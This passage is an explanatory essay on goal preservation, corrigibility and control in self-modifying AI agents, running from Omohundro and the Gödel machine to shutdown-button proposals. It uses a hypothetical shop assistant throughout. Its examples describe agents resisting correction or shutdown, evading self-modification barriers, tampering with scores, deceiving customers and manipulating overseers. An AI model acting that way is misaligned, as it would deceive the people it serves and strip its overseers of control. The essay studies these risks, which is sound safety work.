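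People with an addiction often want to stop, which makes it hard to equate their values with whatever their reward signal reinforces. Byrnes's account of self-image suggests that imagining how you appear to people you admire can make you want to be sober, even while the drug strengthens the craving. The same core trained both desires, so preserving it does not determine which will prevail.

### Contraception

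Contraception separates the sex drive from reproduction without interfering with the reward signal. Through most of human history, sex led to children often enough for natural selection to favour drives towards sex and caring for infants. A separate desire for as many descendants as possible was unnecessary and would have been hard to build in. Byrnes points out that "biological descendant" is a learned concept, which some people never acquire, so genes could not attach a reward to it directly.

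Reliable contraception let people act on their sexual drives without having children. Women worldwide now have a little over two children on average, down from about five in the early 1960s. Contraception is only part of the reason, since lower child mortality, education and the cost of raising children have also changed how many children people want. Many people still want children, and selection may strengthen that desire over many generations, but contraception spread within a few decades.

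A couple who use contraception need not be mistaken about what they value. Their drives no longer have the effect for which selection favoured them, but nobody intended that effect. The furniture seller, by contrast, chooses a reward for a purpose. Suppose she rewards her assistant for high customer ratings because, at first, customers give them when their tables arrive on the promised day. The assistant then gains the power to issue discount vouchers. It learns to give customers a false delivery date followed by a generous voucher, because this earns a better rating than a true date. The reward is still the one she chose. She can replace it as soon as she notices the problem, but she'll also have to retrain the habits it has already produced.

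## The utility function as a protected part: the Gödel machine and later proposals

The furniture seller has to retrain her assistant's habits because a reward trains goals without containing them. An assistant could instead keep its goal in one explicit part, such as a utility function, and consult that part before every decision. Replacing the goal would then redirect all the assistant's skills at once, and the assistant could rewrite its skills without changing the goal. None of the biological cases has such a part, but a programmer can build one, and an agent that has one may have its own reasons to protect it.

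### Why keep the goal separate

Suppose the assistant is tidying its scheduling tool and finds a line that adds two days to every delivery date. The owner added it because the workshop often runs late, but she didn't record her reason in the code. So the assistant deletes the line to make the dates match the calendar, and customers start getting delivery dates that the workshop often misses. If the assistant had a separate goal of giving dates the workshop can meet, it could have scored both versions of the tool against that goal before choosing one.

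The AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects capable agents to make this separation themselves. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, he points out that builders may bury an agent's goals somewhere in an algorithm. An agent that can foresee rewriting itself has a reason to work out what those goals are and state them clearly, so that later versions will still serve them.

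The strongest reason to separate out the utility function is that the agent may then protect it. A designer could try to stop an agent from changing itself with barriers in the operating system or an aversion to editing its own code. Omohundro argues that a capable agent would treat either one as a problem to solve. It might build a second program to run the changed code, or add a new layer on top of its old code and edit only that. Such safeguards weaken as the agent becomes more capable, but if the agent itself wants to keep its goal, greater ability makes the goal safer. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the utility function as a system's most precious part, and predicts that agents will protect their data with spare copies in different places, error checks and defences against intruders.

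### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, counts goal preservation among an advanced AI's "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects their results to serve its goal.
2. It can foresee that a change to its goal would change what it does later.
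3. It judges those later actions by the goal it has now.
4. A version of the agent with a different goal would achieve less of the present one.

The agent will therefore rate the change below keeping its goal, and will resist unless resisting would set back that goal more than the change would. In the example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, someone tries to make a chess robot value checkers as well. Suppose the robot can play ten games a day and would split them equally after the change. The changed robot would be content with five games of each, but the current robot values only chess, so it compares ten games of chess with five and refuses the change.

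Omohundro also argues that agents will come to have utility functions. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel, and a rival could make money by selling them each leg of the trip. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is safe from this kind of loss only if it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competition and natural selection push agents to fix only the inconsistencies that are already being exploited, but a self-improving agent could look for all of them in advance.

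That argument does not show that the agent will have a separate part for its goal. An agent can behave as if it maximised a utility function without storing one anywhere, so consistent choices are weak evidence about its architecture. Omohundro's argument about later rewrites better supports an explicit goal, but it applies only to an agent that already has fairly definite goals and plans far ahead.

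Omohundro accepts three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent could serve its original goals by adding a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even at a loss, and showing the new utility function to its rivals. If a timber merchant knew that the assistant would cancel every order after one late delivery, whatever the cost, the merchant might deliver on time.

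### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that uses this kind of reasoning to decide every edit. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Proofs need starting assumptions, so the initial code includes six kinds of axioms.

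| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the computer's memory changes from one step to the next | The counter that marks the current instruction goes up by one |
| Reward | What inputs are worth and what actions cost | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond to outputs | The next input depends only on the current state of the world |
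| Uncertainty | The rules of arithmetic, probability and handling text | The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 |
| Initial state | What the memory held at the start, including the program | Positions 7 to 9 held 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible |

The machine can therefore reason about its own code, including the part that does the reasoning. Schmidhuber points out that this is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

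The proof searcher tests small programs that write proofs. Such a program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains at that moment, so every line is valid if the axioms are true. A program can also propose a rewrite of the machine's code, which Schmidhuber calls a *switchprog*.

The search proceeds in phases, and shorter programs get more time. In phase *i*, the searcher multiplies 2ⁱ by each program's probability and runs the program for up to that many steps. If the programming language had only two instructions, a program of length *n* would have a probability of 1/2ⁿ. A program of three instructions would then get 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10, when programs of ten instructions would get their first step. This method finds a proof within a fixed multiple of the time that the best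 proof-writing program would need alone. If that program had 100 instructions, the multiple would be about 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰.

**The condition.** The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new code at time *t*) > u(keep the present code at time *t*)

Here *u* is the machine's current utility function. When a proof ends with such a statement, the machine checks that time *t* has not passed, waits until then, and transfers control to the rewrite.

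The right-hand side includes everything the present code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the present code would earn 200 units of reward if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would raise this to 240. If the machine could expect to earn 260 by searching for another week and then making a better rewrite, the right-hand side is 260, and the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is worth making now. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem uses this reasoning to show that any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because a machine with contradictory axioms could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite was useful.

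**Changes to the goal.** The same condition applies when the proposed rewrite replaces the utility function. Suppose the new function gives every outcome the highest possible score. Those scores do not count in favour of the change, because the *u* on both sides of the condition is the present utility function. If the changed machine would stop working and earn 50 units of reward, the comparison is between 50 and 260, and no proof in favour of the change exists as long as the axioms are true.

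Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. For example, it might replace a slow formula with a faster one that gives the same scores, and use the time saved to earn more reward. The condition also protects against damage from later rewrites, because if a rewrite would weaken the test for future ones, the expected harm counts against it.

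The Gödel machine therefore protects its goal without making it unchangeable. A rewrite can alter the utility function, the proof searcher and even the condition for rewrites. The few things it cannot alter, such as the clock and the incoming data, belong to the hardware.

But the goal the machine keeps may not be the one its designer intended. In Schmidhuber's standard version, the utility function adds up reward signals that arrive as inputs. He considers an environment where the machine would get the most reward by activating a pleasure centre as quickly as possible for ever. There, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. It would still be following its original utility function, much as a drug can take over an animal's reward signal without altering the animal's innate circuits.

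The demand for proof also rules out many good edits. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time and memory long before it reached that limit. Schmidhuber thinks some improvements would still have short proofs. For instance, to justify doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine only has to show that the time saved over the rest of its lifetime exceeds the few moments the change takes.

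### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Omohundro's argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, that the agent has foresight and that it judges by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when an agent lacks either of these. In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next utility function, or its next policy. Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and discovers a bug. Besides moves, the interface accepts a command that makes the program's utility function return 1 in every situation.

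An agent in this model chooses the action with the highest value *Q*. *Hedonistic*, *ignorant* and *realistic* agents calculate it differently:

```
Hedonistic:  Q = E[ u_next + γ · V(current policy) ]
Ignorant:    Q = E[ u_now  + γ · V(current policy) ]
Realistic:   Q = E[ u_now  + γ · V(next policy)    ]
```

E is the expected value, given the agent's beliefs about what it will observe. The agent's present utility function is *u_now*, and its action selects the next one, *u_next*. *V* is the value of everything after this step, calculated the same way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The ignorant and realistic agents score all later steps with *u_now*, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it would have just selected.

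The policy in brackets is the one the agent expects to follow later. Hedonistic and ignorant agents expect to keep following their current policy, even after an action that replaces it. The realistic agent takes the replacement into account.

The furniture seller's assistant could face the same choice as the chess program. Its current utility function scores each day by the share of customers who get a true delivery date. It checks every date with the workshop and scores 0.9. A bug now lets it switch to a function that scores every day 1. After the switch, it would have no reason to check dates, so we assume it would quote the first free day on the calendar and give only 0.3 of its customers a true date. It would still check dates on the day of the switch. With γ at 0.5, the later days have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so together they count as much as the day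 of the switch.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | Keeps the function |

The hedonistic assistant switches because it scores its future with the function that is easy to satisfy. The ignorant assistant uses the right function but expects to keep checking dates whether or not it switches, so it sees no difference and may switch by accident. Only the realistic assistant foresees that, by the original function, either of them would get 1.2 after switching.

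Everitt and colleagues note that the hedonistic assistant would switch to the new function even if it predicted its later behaviour correctly, because that function also gives false dates a score of 1. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard for people to stop.

### What the theorem assumes

The central theorem in Everitt and colleagues' paper is that a realistic agent starting with the best possible policy will only change into versions that do equally well by its original utility function. In outline, suppose the agent is about to install a policy that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent's beliefs give every observation at least a small chance, installing this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, so it could not have been the best action. The same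 reasoning applies to every later version.

Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one of the best policies for an agent of this kind never modifies itself. That result is weaker than it sounds, because it also holds for an ignorant agent, which could just as well follow another policy that ruins it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every policy that is best for a realistic agent. It holds even if the agent can make any change at any moment, and it does not require the utility function to penalise self-modification. A penalty might also discourage useful edits, such as one that makes the agent faster without changing its behaviour.

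The result depends on several assumptions:

- The first policy is already the best one possible, given the agent's beliefs.
- The agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how.
- Neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the modifications themselves, only on actions in the world and what the agent observes.
- Only the agent changes its utility function. The model does not include anyone else who might do so.

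The assumption about modifications excludes Omohundro's exceptions. If what the agent observes cannot depend directly on its utility function, a rival cannot read that function, so the agent cannot deter the rival by adopting a desire for revenge. The agent also cannot value having a particular utility function, or free useful memory by deleting part of its own. The theorem is compatible with Shulman's point because it concerns a world in which nobody can look inside the agent.

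The assumption that the agent's first policy is already optimal is more restrictive for the design of self-improving agents. An agent that already acts as well as possible can't improve, so the only changes left for it are harmless ones. The Gödel machine covers an agent that starts badly and gets better, but it needs a proof for each step. The furniture seller's assistant has neither a perfect policy nor proofs, so it has to estimate the effects of its edits with limited reasoning and can make mistakes.

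Even a perfect realistic agent might corrupt the information that its utility function uses. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess program would refuse to change its utility function but might alter the chessboard software so that it reported wins. Omohundro describes a similar danger, in which a robot whose goal is to make its count of victories large can increase the count without playing. His remedy is to define the goal as winning games in the world, which a larger count does not achieve. But the robot still has to learn from its sensors and records whether it has won, so the designer also needs to protect those or give the robot a reason to want them accurate.

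A realistic agent would also keep a mistaken goal and resist its designers' attempts to correct it, like the assistant that restored the owner's rule about delays.

### A goal stack with a fixed top layer

Today's language-model agents do not prove theorems about their edits, and nobody can write down their policies in a form that would show them to be the best possible. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, points out that practical systems replace the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that keeps modified versions according to their benchmark scores. Yang's own proposal, from July 2026, arranges an agent's goals in five layers:

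| Layer | Content | How it could look in the furniture business |
|---|---|---|
| G₀ | Unchangeable safety constitution | Never deceive a customer |
| G₁ | Founding mission | Run the shop's correspondence, accounts and orders |
| G₂ | Owner's goal | Sell the remaining oak tables by March |
| G₃ | Improvement goal drawn from experience | Ask the owner fewer unnecessary questions |
| G₄ | Current task | Answer this email |

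A lower layer can narrow what the layers above it allow but cannot override them. The goal of selling oak tables can affect which table the assistant recommends, but it cannot permit a false claim about the wood. The agent can adopt a new improvement goal by itself if the goal fits within the layers above, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a limit on time or budget, and can be undone. Changing the founding mission requires the owner's approval.

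To protect this stack, Yang's design treats the agent as an untrusted source of proposals and leaves decisions to a separate system that the agent cannot write to. This system holds the permissions, the hidden tests, the record of past changes, earlier versions and the means of shutting the agent down. It accepts a modified version only if that version beats the old one by a set margin on tasks reserved for testing, reaches a required safety score and stays below a limit on added risk. The new version can gain only approved permissions, and the old version must remain available.

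Omohundro expected a capable agent to work around this kind of barrier. To address that danger, Yang's safeguards go further than a simple locked file and place the controls for high-risk systems on a different computer. But their strength still depends on how well that computer resists an agent that wants to change the controls, whereas a realistic agent would not want to change its utility function.

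The stack also relies on the evaluator more than the fixed top layer might suggest. A new version of the assistant could tell customers "only two left" when the workshop can easily make more. Someone has to decide whether this narrows the rule against deception or breaks it. If the safety tests don't include such a case, the system could accept the new version, and the rule would in practice permit more than the owner intended.

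None of this has experimental support yet. Yang presents the paper as a proposal, without an implementation or a controlled user study. It lists nine hypotheses for later work, but none is about whether an unchangeable top layer keeps an agent's goals stable. The closest is that outside checks and protected tests will let through fewer bad versions of an agent than the agent's own judgement would. Yang also concedes that no set of tests can prove an unrestricted self-modifying system safe.

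### A core that resists change by degrees

Goals inside a neural network are not written as text that can be locked, so another approach is to penalize certain internal changes during training. Samuel Pedrielli, an independent researcher, proposes that an AI's "identity" should consist of three nested levels, each a list of numbers that the system derives from the network's activity. The core is at the centre, surrounded by the self-model and then the world-model.

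Training would penalise abrupt changes in a level over time and large differences between neighbouring levels. A designer who wanted change to be hardest at the centre would give the core the heaviest penalty. Suppose the penalty were the square of a change multiplied by a weight, with a weight of 10 for the core and 1 for the world-model. A change of 0.2 would then incur a penalty of 0.4 in the core but only 0.04 in the world-model, so the outer level could learn quickly while the core changed slowly.

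A penalty of this form is much better at preventing sudden changes than gradual ones. With a weight of 1, a single change of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction reach the same place with a total penalty of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A penalty on the distance from the original core would prevent this, but it would also make a mistaken core harder to correct. The penalty on differences between levels could also cause drift, because a large change in the world-model may pull the self-model after it, and then the core.

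Pedrielli also connects the core to human welfare, because a stable list of numbers is not yet a goal. A simple fixed function estimates welfare from the core, and training compares the estimate with ratings from people whose judgements reach the system by a separate route. The separate route is meant to make it harder for the AI to raise its own score. Pedrielli acknowledges that if the estimate is wrong, a system that optimises it may still move away from welfare itself.

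Pedrielli's note proposes an experiment comparing three versions of the same model: an ordinary one without the identity levels, one with the levels, and a full one with both the levels and the link to welfare. The ordinary version would get as much extra training as the others, so that training alone could not explain any advantage. For the design to pass, the full version would have to do better than the levels-only version, and the levels-only version better than the ordinary one, on at least two thirds of the measures. The design would fail if the full version did more than 5% worse than the ordinary one on its tasks.

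The note reports no results from this experiment, which leaves untested the claims that the levels reduce goal drift and that the welfare link helps. One measure is how stable the direction of the core's numbers is over time. It could be high even if the core no longer influenced the rest of the network, so the other measures would have to show that the core still affects what the model does.

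## What protecting a goal does not secure: reasoning errors, lost learning and mistaken values

A utility function in a locked file, like the stable core of a network, can lose its influence on what the agent does. Even a goal that keeps its influence can lead to bad results, because the agent may misjudge how to achieve it or edit itself until it can no longer learn, or the goal may have been wrong from the start.

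### When a locked goal gets false information

Excess optimism alone could lead the furniture seller's assistant to promise dates it would once have checked, even though its utilities stayed the same. If the assistant rewrote the routine that predicts the results of its actions, it could end up pursuing an entirely different goal even though its utility function was still locked.

Suppose the locked function still gives −10 for a misled customer and +2 for an honest sale. The new routine finds the reply that would close the most sales, then assigns it a 1% chance of misleading the customer and every other reply a 100% chance. The chosen reply scores 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 2 = 1.88, and the others score −10. The assistant now maximises sales, although its utility function is intact and its arithmetic is correct. It could arrive at such a routine by trial and error, without anyone designing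 it, if it keeps whichever prediction tool brings in the most orders.

Locking the prediction routine as well would stop the assistant from learning to predict better. A rule against edits that sharply raise the expected score would also block an edit that leads to a much better plan. The owner could test the routine on old orders whose delivery dates she knows, but it might predict those dates correctly and still distort its other predictions.

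An agent could instead be layered like an operating system, which runs a small kernel with full access to the machine in its innermost layer, ring 0, and ordinary applications in outer layers with fewer permissions. A mistake in ring 0 can crash everything, and a utility function is hard to write without mistakes. So a designer could put the utility function in an outer layer and reserve the innermost one for a small, reliable program that blocks edits that would make the agent unstable or give it improper permissions.

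Such a program could easily check whether an edit opens the bank account or deletes the last backup. Detecting that a prediction tool distorts delivery dates is much harder, and nobody has shown that a small program could do it. The program would also have to detect whether the assistant had started an unchecked copy of itself on another computer without changing its own code.

A limited check is still useful alongside others. If two checks each miss one harmful edit in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But checks that rely on the same false predictions will miss the same edits. The owner would get more independent evidence by comparing promised dates with the workshop's record of when each table left.

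### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem, that a realistic agent will not edit itself in ways that harm its original goal, assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same kind of model for agents that fall slightly short of perfection. These agents can replace their policy but not their utility function. The paper defines four kinds of imperfection, using ε for the size of the error:

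- An *ε-optimiser* may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent has beliefs about its next observation that are wrong by up to ε in probability.
- An *ε-impatient* agent gives too little weight to the future.

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents still choose perfectly by their own faulty standards. They reject any edit that looks worse by those standards, so self-modification does not increase their losses over time. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, a misaligned agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is again the factor that discounts later steps.

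The loss can grow only for the ε-optimiser. From step *t* onwards, its expected loss can be as large as

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that any agent can lose. Suppose the assistant has an ε of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, and each step is a day. It can then earn at most 10 units from any day onwards.

| Day | Largest expected loss from that day onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
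| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

A misaligned agent with the same ε could lose up to 2 units, but that limit would be the same every day.

The growth comes from discounting. On day 1, the assistant values a unit earned on day 45 at 0.9⁴⁴, or slightly less than 0.01. Losing all 10 units from day 45 onwards therefore looks like a loss of less than 0.1, which is within its margin of error. It could start a chain in which each version gives true delivery dates and installs the next, until version 45 and all its successors give false ones. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain to show that their bound is nearly exact.

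More careful reasoning only postpones the problem. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would delay the same losses by about 22 days. Knowing its own margin of error would not necessarily help the assistant either, because its reasoning about that margin would be subject to the same error.

These figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any edit it likes and that nobody corrects it. Outside correction is the most promising remedy. If the owner could confirm every 30 days that the current version was again within 0.1 of the best possible, the growth would start over each time and the loss would stay below about 2.4. But she would need a way to judge the assistant's long-term plans more accurately than the assistant does.

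### Editing away the ability to learn

An edit can improve an agent's results on the data it has and still make it worse at learning from new data. Suppose the assistant predicts from the price of a table whether the customer will return it. It starts with a simple formula and adds a higher power of the price whenever this improves the fit to last month's 30 orders. Once it reaches the 29th power, the formula can match any pattern of returns among 30 different prices, even a random one, so a perfect match is no evidence that the assistant has learned anything about the next customer.

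*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a general theory. The paper divides self-modification into five *axes*.

| Axis | What the agent changes | Example in the furniture business |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns from data | Adjusting a forecast more after each error |
| Representational | Which patterns it can express | Adding a higher power to the formula |
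| Architectural | How its parts connect | Letting a planner pass jobs to the other tools |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Moving to a computer with a small fixed memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves edits | Considering only edits to the scheduling tool |

Representational and architectural edits can increase the agent's *capacity*, which for yes-or-no predictions is the largest number of examples for which it could match every possible pattern of answers. A formula that goes up to the 29th power has a capacity of 30. Algorithmic and metacognitive edits mostly affect which predictions the agent finds, rather than which it could express. Changing the substrate can destroy learning in another way, because an agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot learn some problems that are easy for an ordinary computer.

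Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the whole set of prediction rules it could reach by editing itself has a capacity below some fixed limit. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably come close to the best prediction rule available to it, wherever the examples come from. The limit has to apply to the whole set because each rule alone has a capacity of 0, while a large enough set of rules can match any pattern.

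Their safeguard is two tests, or *gates*, that every edit must pass. First, the new version must make clearly fewer errors on examples held out from its training data. Second, all its possible prediction rules must belong to a family of limited capacity, which the designer fixes before looking at those examples. The limit can be higher when the agent has more training data.

To see how the gates work together, suppose that capping the capacity makes it very likely that every rule's measured error rate is within 2 percentage points of its true rate. The owner wants each edit to lower the true error rate by at least 1 point, so the first gate requires a measured improvement of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. If the old version errs on 20% of the test examples and the new one on 15%, the old version's true rate is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%. Without the cap, the assistant could keep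 generating variants until one passed by luck. Requiring a true improvement of at least 1 point also limits the number of edits. If the assistant's true error rate starts at 18% and the best rule in the family has a rate of 8%, it can make at most ten accepted edits.

The guarantee assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but customers in December may differ from those in June, and the assistant's own emails affect what they do. The capacity limit may also be much stricter than necessary, since large neural networks often learn well despite their enormous capacity. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that an agent that can keep adding capacity eventually has no such guarantee. They also consider it an open problem to measure the capacity of an agent that changes several parts at once.

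Like the owner's tests, the gates protect only what they measure. An assistant could pass both while getting better at predicting which customers would believe a false date. The gates must also be beyond the assistant's control, because an agent that would benefit from a forbidden edit would also benefit from weakening the gate that blocks it. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the gates permanently, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only changes to them that preserve the capacity limit.

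In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, from June 2026, the same researchers argue that an agent can keep performing well while corrections become less effective. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any series of permitted edits, it can still absorb new instructions and corrections and apply them generally. Suppose the assistant learns from both its sales and the owner's corrections, and gives the corrections less weight because they tend to reduce sales. It still processes each correction but changes less in response. It might also learn a correction too narrowly. If she tells it not to invent a shortage of oak tables, it might stop doing so for oak but continue for pine.

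Their experiment used simple classifiers trained on artificial data. One learner stopped after a set amount of training, and another received 2.4 times as much. They were almost equally accurate on new examples, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave both the same small set of corrections and measured the improvement on similar cases that neither had seen. The longer-trained learner improved about 12% less, by 0.0044 compared with 0.0050. This is weak evidence, because the reported spread in each figure was several times larger than the difference, and neither learner had edited itself. The researchers present the experiment only as an illustration.

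Their practical proposals do not depend on that result. The owner could regularly teach a copy of the assistant a new rule and test whether it applies the rule in unfamiliar situations. She could also reserve part of the model for learning from corrections, so that training for sales cannot use it up. The researchers acknowledge that this may reduce performance, but think it is worthwhile when mistakes would be serious.

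### Keeping a mistaken goal

The owner may discover that the goal she protected was wrong. If many other parts have been built around it, as with the Internet Protocol, replacing it will be slow even with the assistant's help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider the harder case in *Corrigibility*, where the agent has reason to resist being corrected. Telling the agent that its programmers meant something else does not remove that reason, because it judges the intended goal by its current goal.

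They want an agent that at least tolerates correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control when it edits itself or builds new agents. Penalizing deception and the blocking of correction would not remove the agent's reason to resist, so it might look for methods the penalties do not cover. Making it uncertain about its goal would not be enough either. If it were trying to learn what satisfies people and concluded that drugs do, it could still resist anyone who wanted to stop it from drugging them.

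Soares and colleagues study a simple version of the problem in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function applies if they don't press it, and another, which rewards shutting down, applies if they do. The combined function should make the agent shut down when told to, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. It should also make the agent ensure that any new agents it builds obey the button, and otherwise leave it free to pursue its normal goal.

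The size of the shutdown reward creates the first difficulty. Suppose the assistant expects normal work to be worth 10 units, and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. The assistant can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding complaints from her, or raise it to 90% by provoking complaints. Either action would reduce the value of its normal work to 9 units.

| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Hide complaints | Provoke complaints |
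|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 20 units | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| Whatever normal work would have earned | **10** | 9 | 9 |

The last row shows Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference*. On shutdown, the agent receives exactly the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely in these ways.

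Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. First, the agent has no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism when it modifies itself. If connecting a new ordering tool to the button took one extra minute, the assistant would leave it unconnected, because with the compensation it loses nothing if shutdown fails. Second, the agent may use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a large order has an even chance of being worth 10 units or falling through and being worth nothing. If the assistant arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the order fails, the order succeeds in every case without a press. The assistant's expected score then rises from 5 to 10 without any increase in sales.

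They concluded in 2015 that the problem was wide open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a solution that, according to the paper, meets all five conditions, even for agents that copy themselves. It replaces the single utility function with five in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The assistant therefore could not accept even a small loss of access to the switch in exchange for any number of sales. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem by requiring obedience only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since people might want an agent to ask for shutdown if its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

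Hudson proposes a method for converting almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent is first given a way to refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to work to prevent them. Its new goal then scores each action by its expected value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. In the table's example, working normally would score 10 and hiding complaints 9 before the bonus, whether or not the assistant accepted the shutdown. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to work normally and accept shutdown, with a score of 10.1.

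The agent receives this score when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later scores, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future. Pressing the button after a failed order would not help either, because the score is calculated as if the agent would refuse the shutdown and accept the failure.

Hudson tested the method in simple grid worlds, where it produced the intended behaviour. Language models given the new goal in their prompts also hid their reasoning much less often from a monitor that could have them shut down. The method does not work for a goal that includes its own preservation, and it needs an extension to cover new agents that the agent creates. The agent must also lose at least a little by blocking updates, or it will have no reason to avoid doing so. Even with these limits, Hudson's result counts against the view that an agent must either protect its goal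 from correction or pursue it badly.

### Letting goals change at a limited rate

A designer could also let the goal change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that immutable parts will work in systems at or above human level. The adaptable parts may bypass them, or the system may persuade or bribe people to modify them. Human values are also ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them might not be consistent.

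Goertzel proposes giving the agent a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. One version aims for stability using a mathematical result about contraction mappings, which are rules that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If each revision halved the distance between two sets of goals, a distance of 8 would become 4, then 2, then 1, and repeated revision would lead both to the same end point. That end point depends on the revision rule, not the starting goals, so a bad rule would gradually replace even good starting goals.

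The other version, *moderated goal evolution*, lets the goals change but limits how fast. Goertzel also suggests combining the two, so that an agent revises its goals gradually when it understands its situation and holds them steady when it is very uncertain. The 2024 paper gives only proof sketches.

Goertzel's 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back* treats the pace of change as a balance between disruption and repair. A gate checks deliberate edits, while repair processes use the agent's memories and habits to restore a damaged goal. Both are needed because the gate cannot stop gradual losses through forgetting or data corruption, and repair cannot undo a single edit that is too large.

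Suppose each round of edits and damage moves the assistant up to 2 units away from its goal, and repair then halves the distance. Repair will always bring it back to within 2 units. If repair recovered only 1 unit per round, the distance could grow by 1 each time without limit, even if the edits were no larger than before. The gate's decision should therefore depend on how well the assistant has recovered from earlier changes, and it might reject an edit today that it would accept next week. Longer pauses for repair would allow larger edits. Goertzel says these quantities can be measured by damaging copies of an agent and timing their recovery, but gives no results yet.

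A reader of the essay objected that this mechanism measures only how far the agent has moved from its current goal, so it cannot distinguish damage from a justified correction. To remove her mistaken rule about delays permanently, the owner would have to change both the stored rule and what the repair process restores. The agent would also need a secure way to recognise that the change came from her.

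Yang's goal stack provides part of this, because the owner has to approve changes to the agent's privacy policy, the people it serves and the limits on its independence, as well as to its mission. But her decision depends on what the agent tells her, and an agent with a mistaken goal could have reason to convince her that it is the goal she intended.

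## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs under a fixed evaluator

The original Gödel machine edits itself only when it can prove that the edit helps, which is hardly ever possible for real programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own programs, and it scores each new version on programming tasks. The agents cannot change the tasks or the scoring, which correspond to the tests the furniture seller keeps on a separate machine.

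### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

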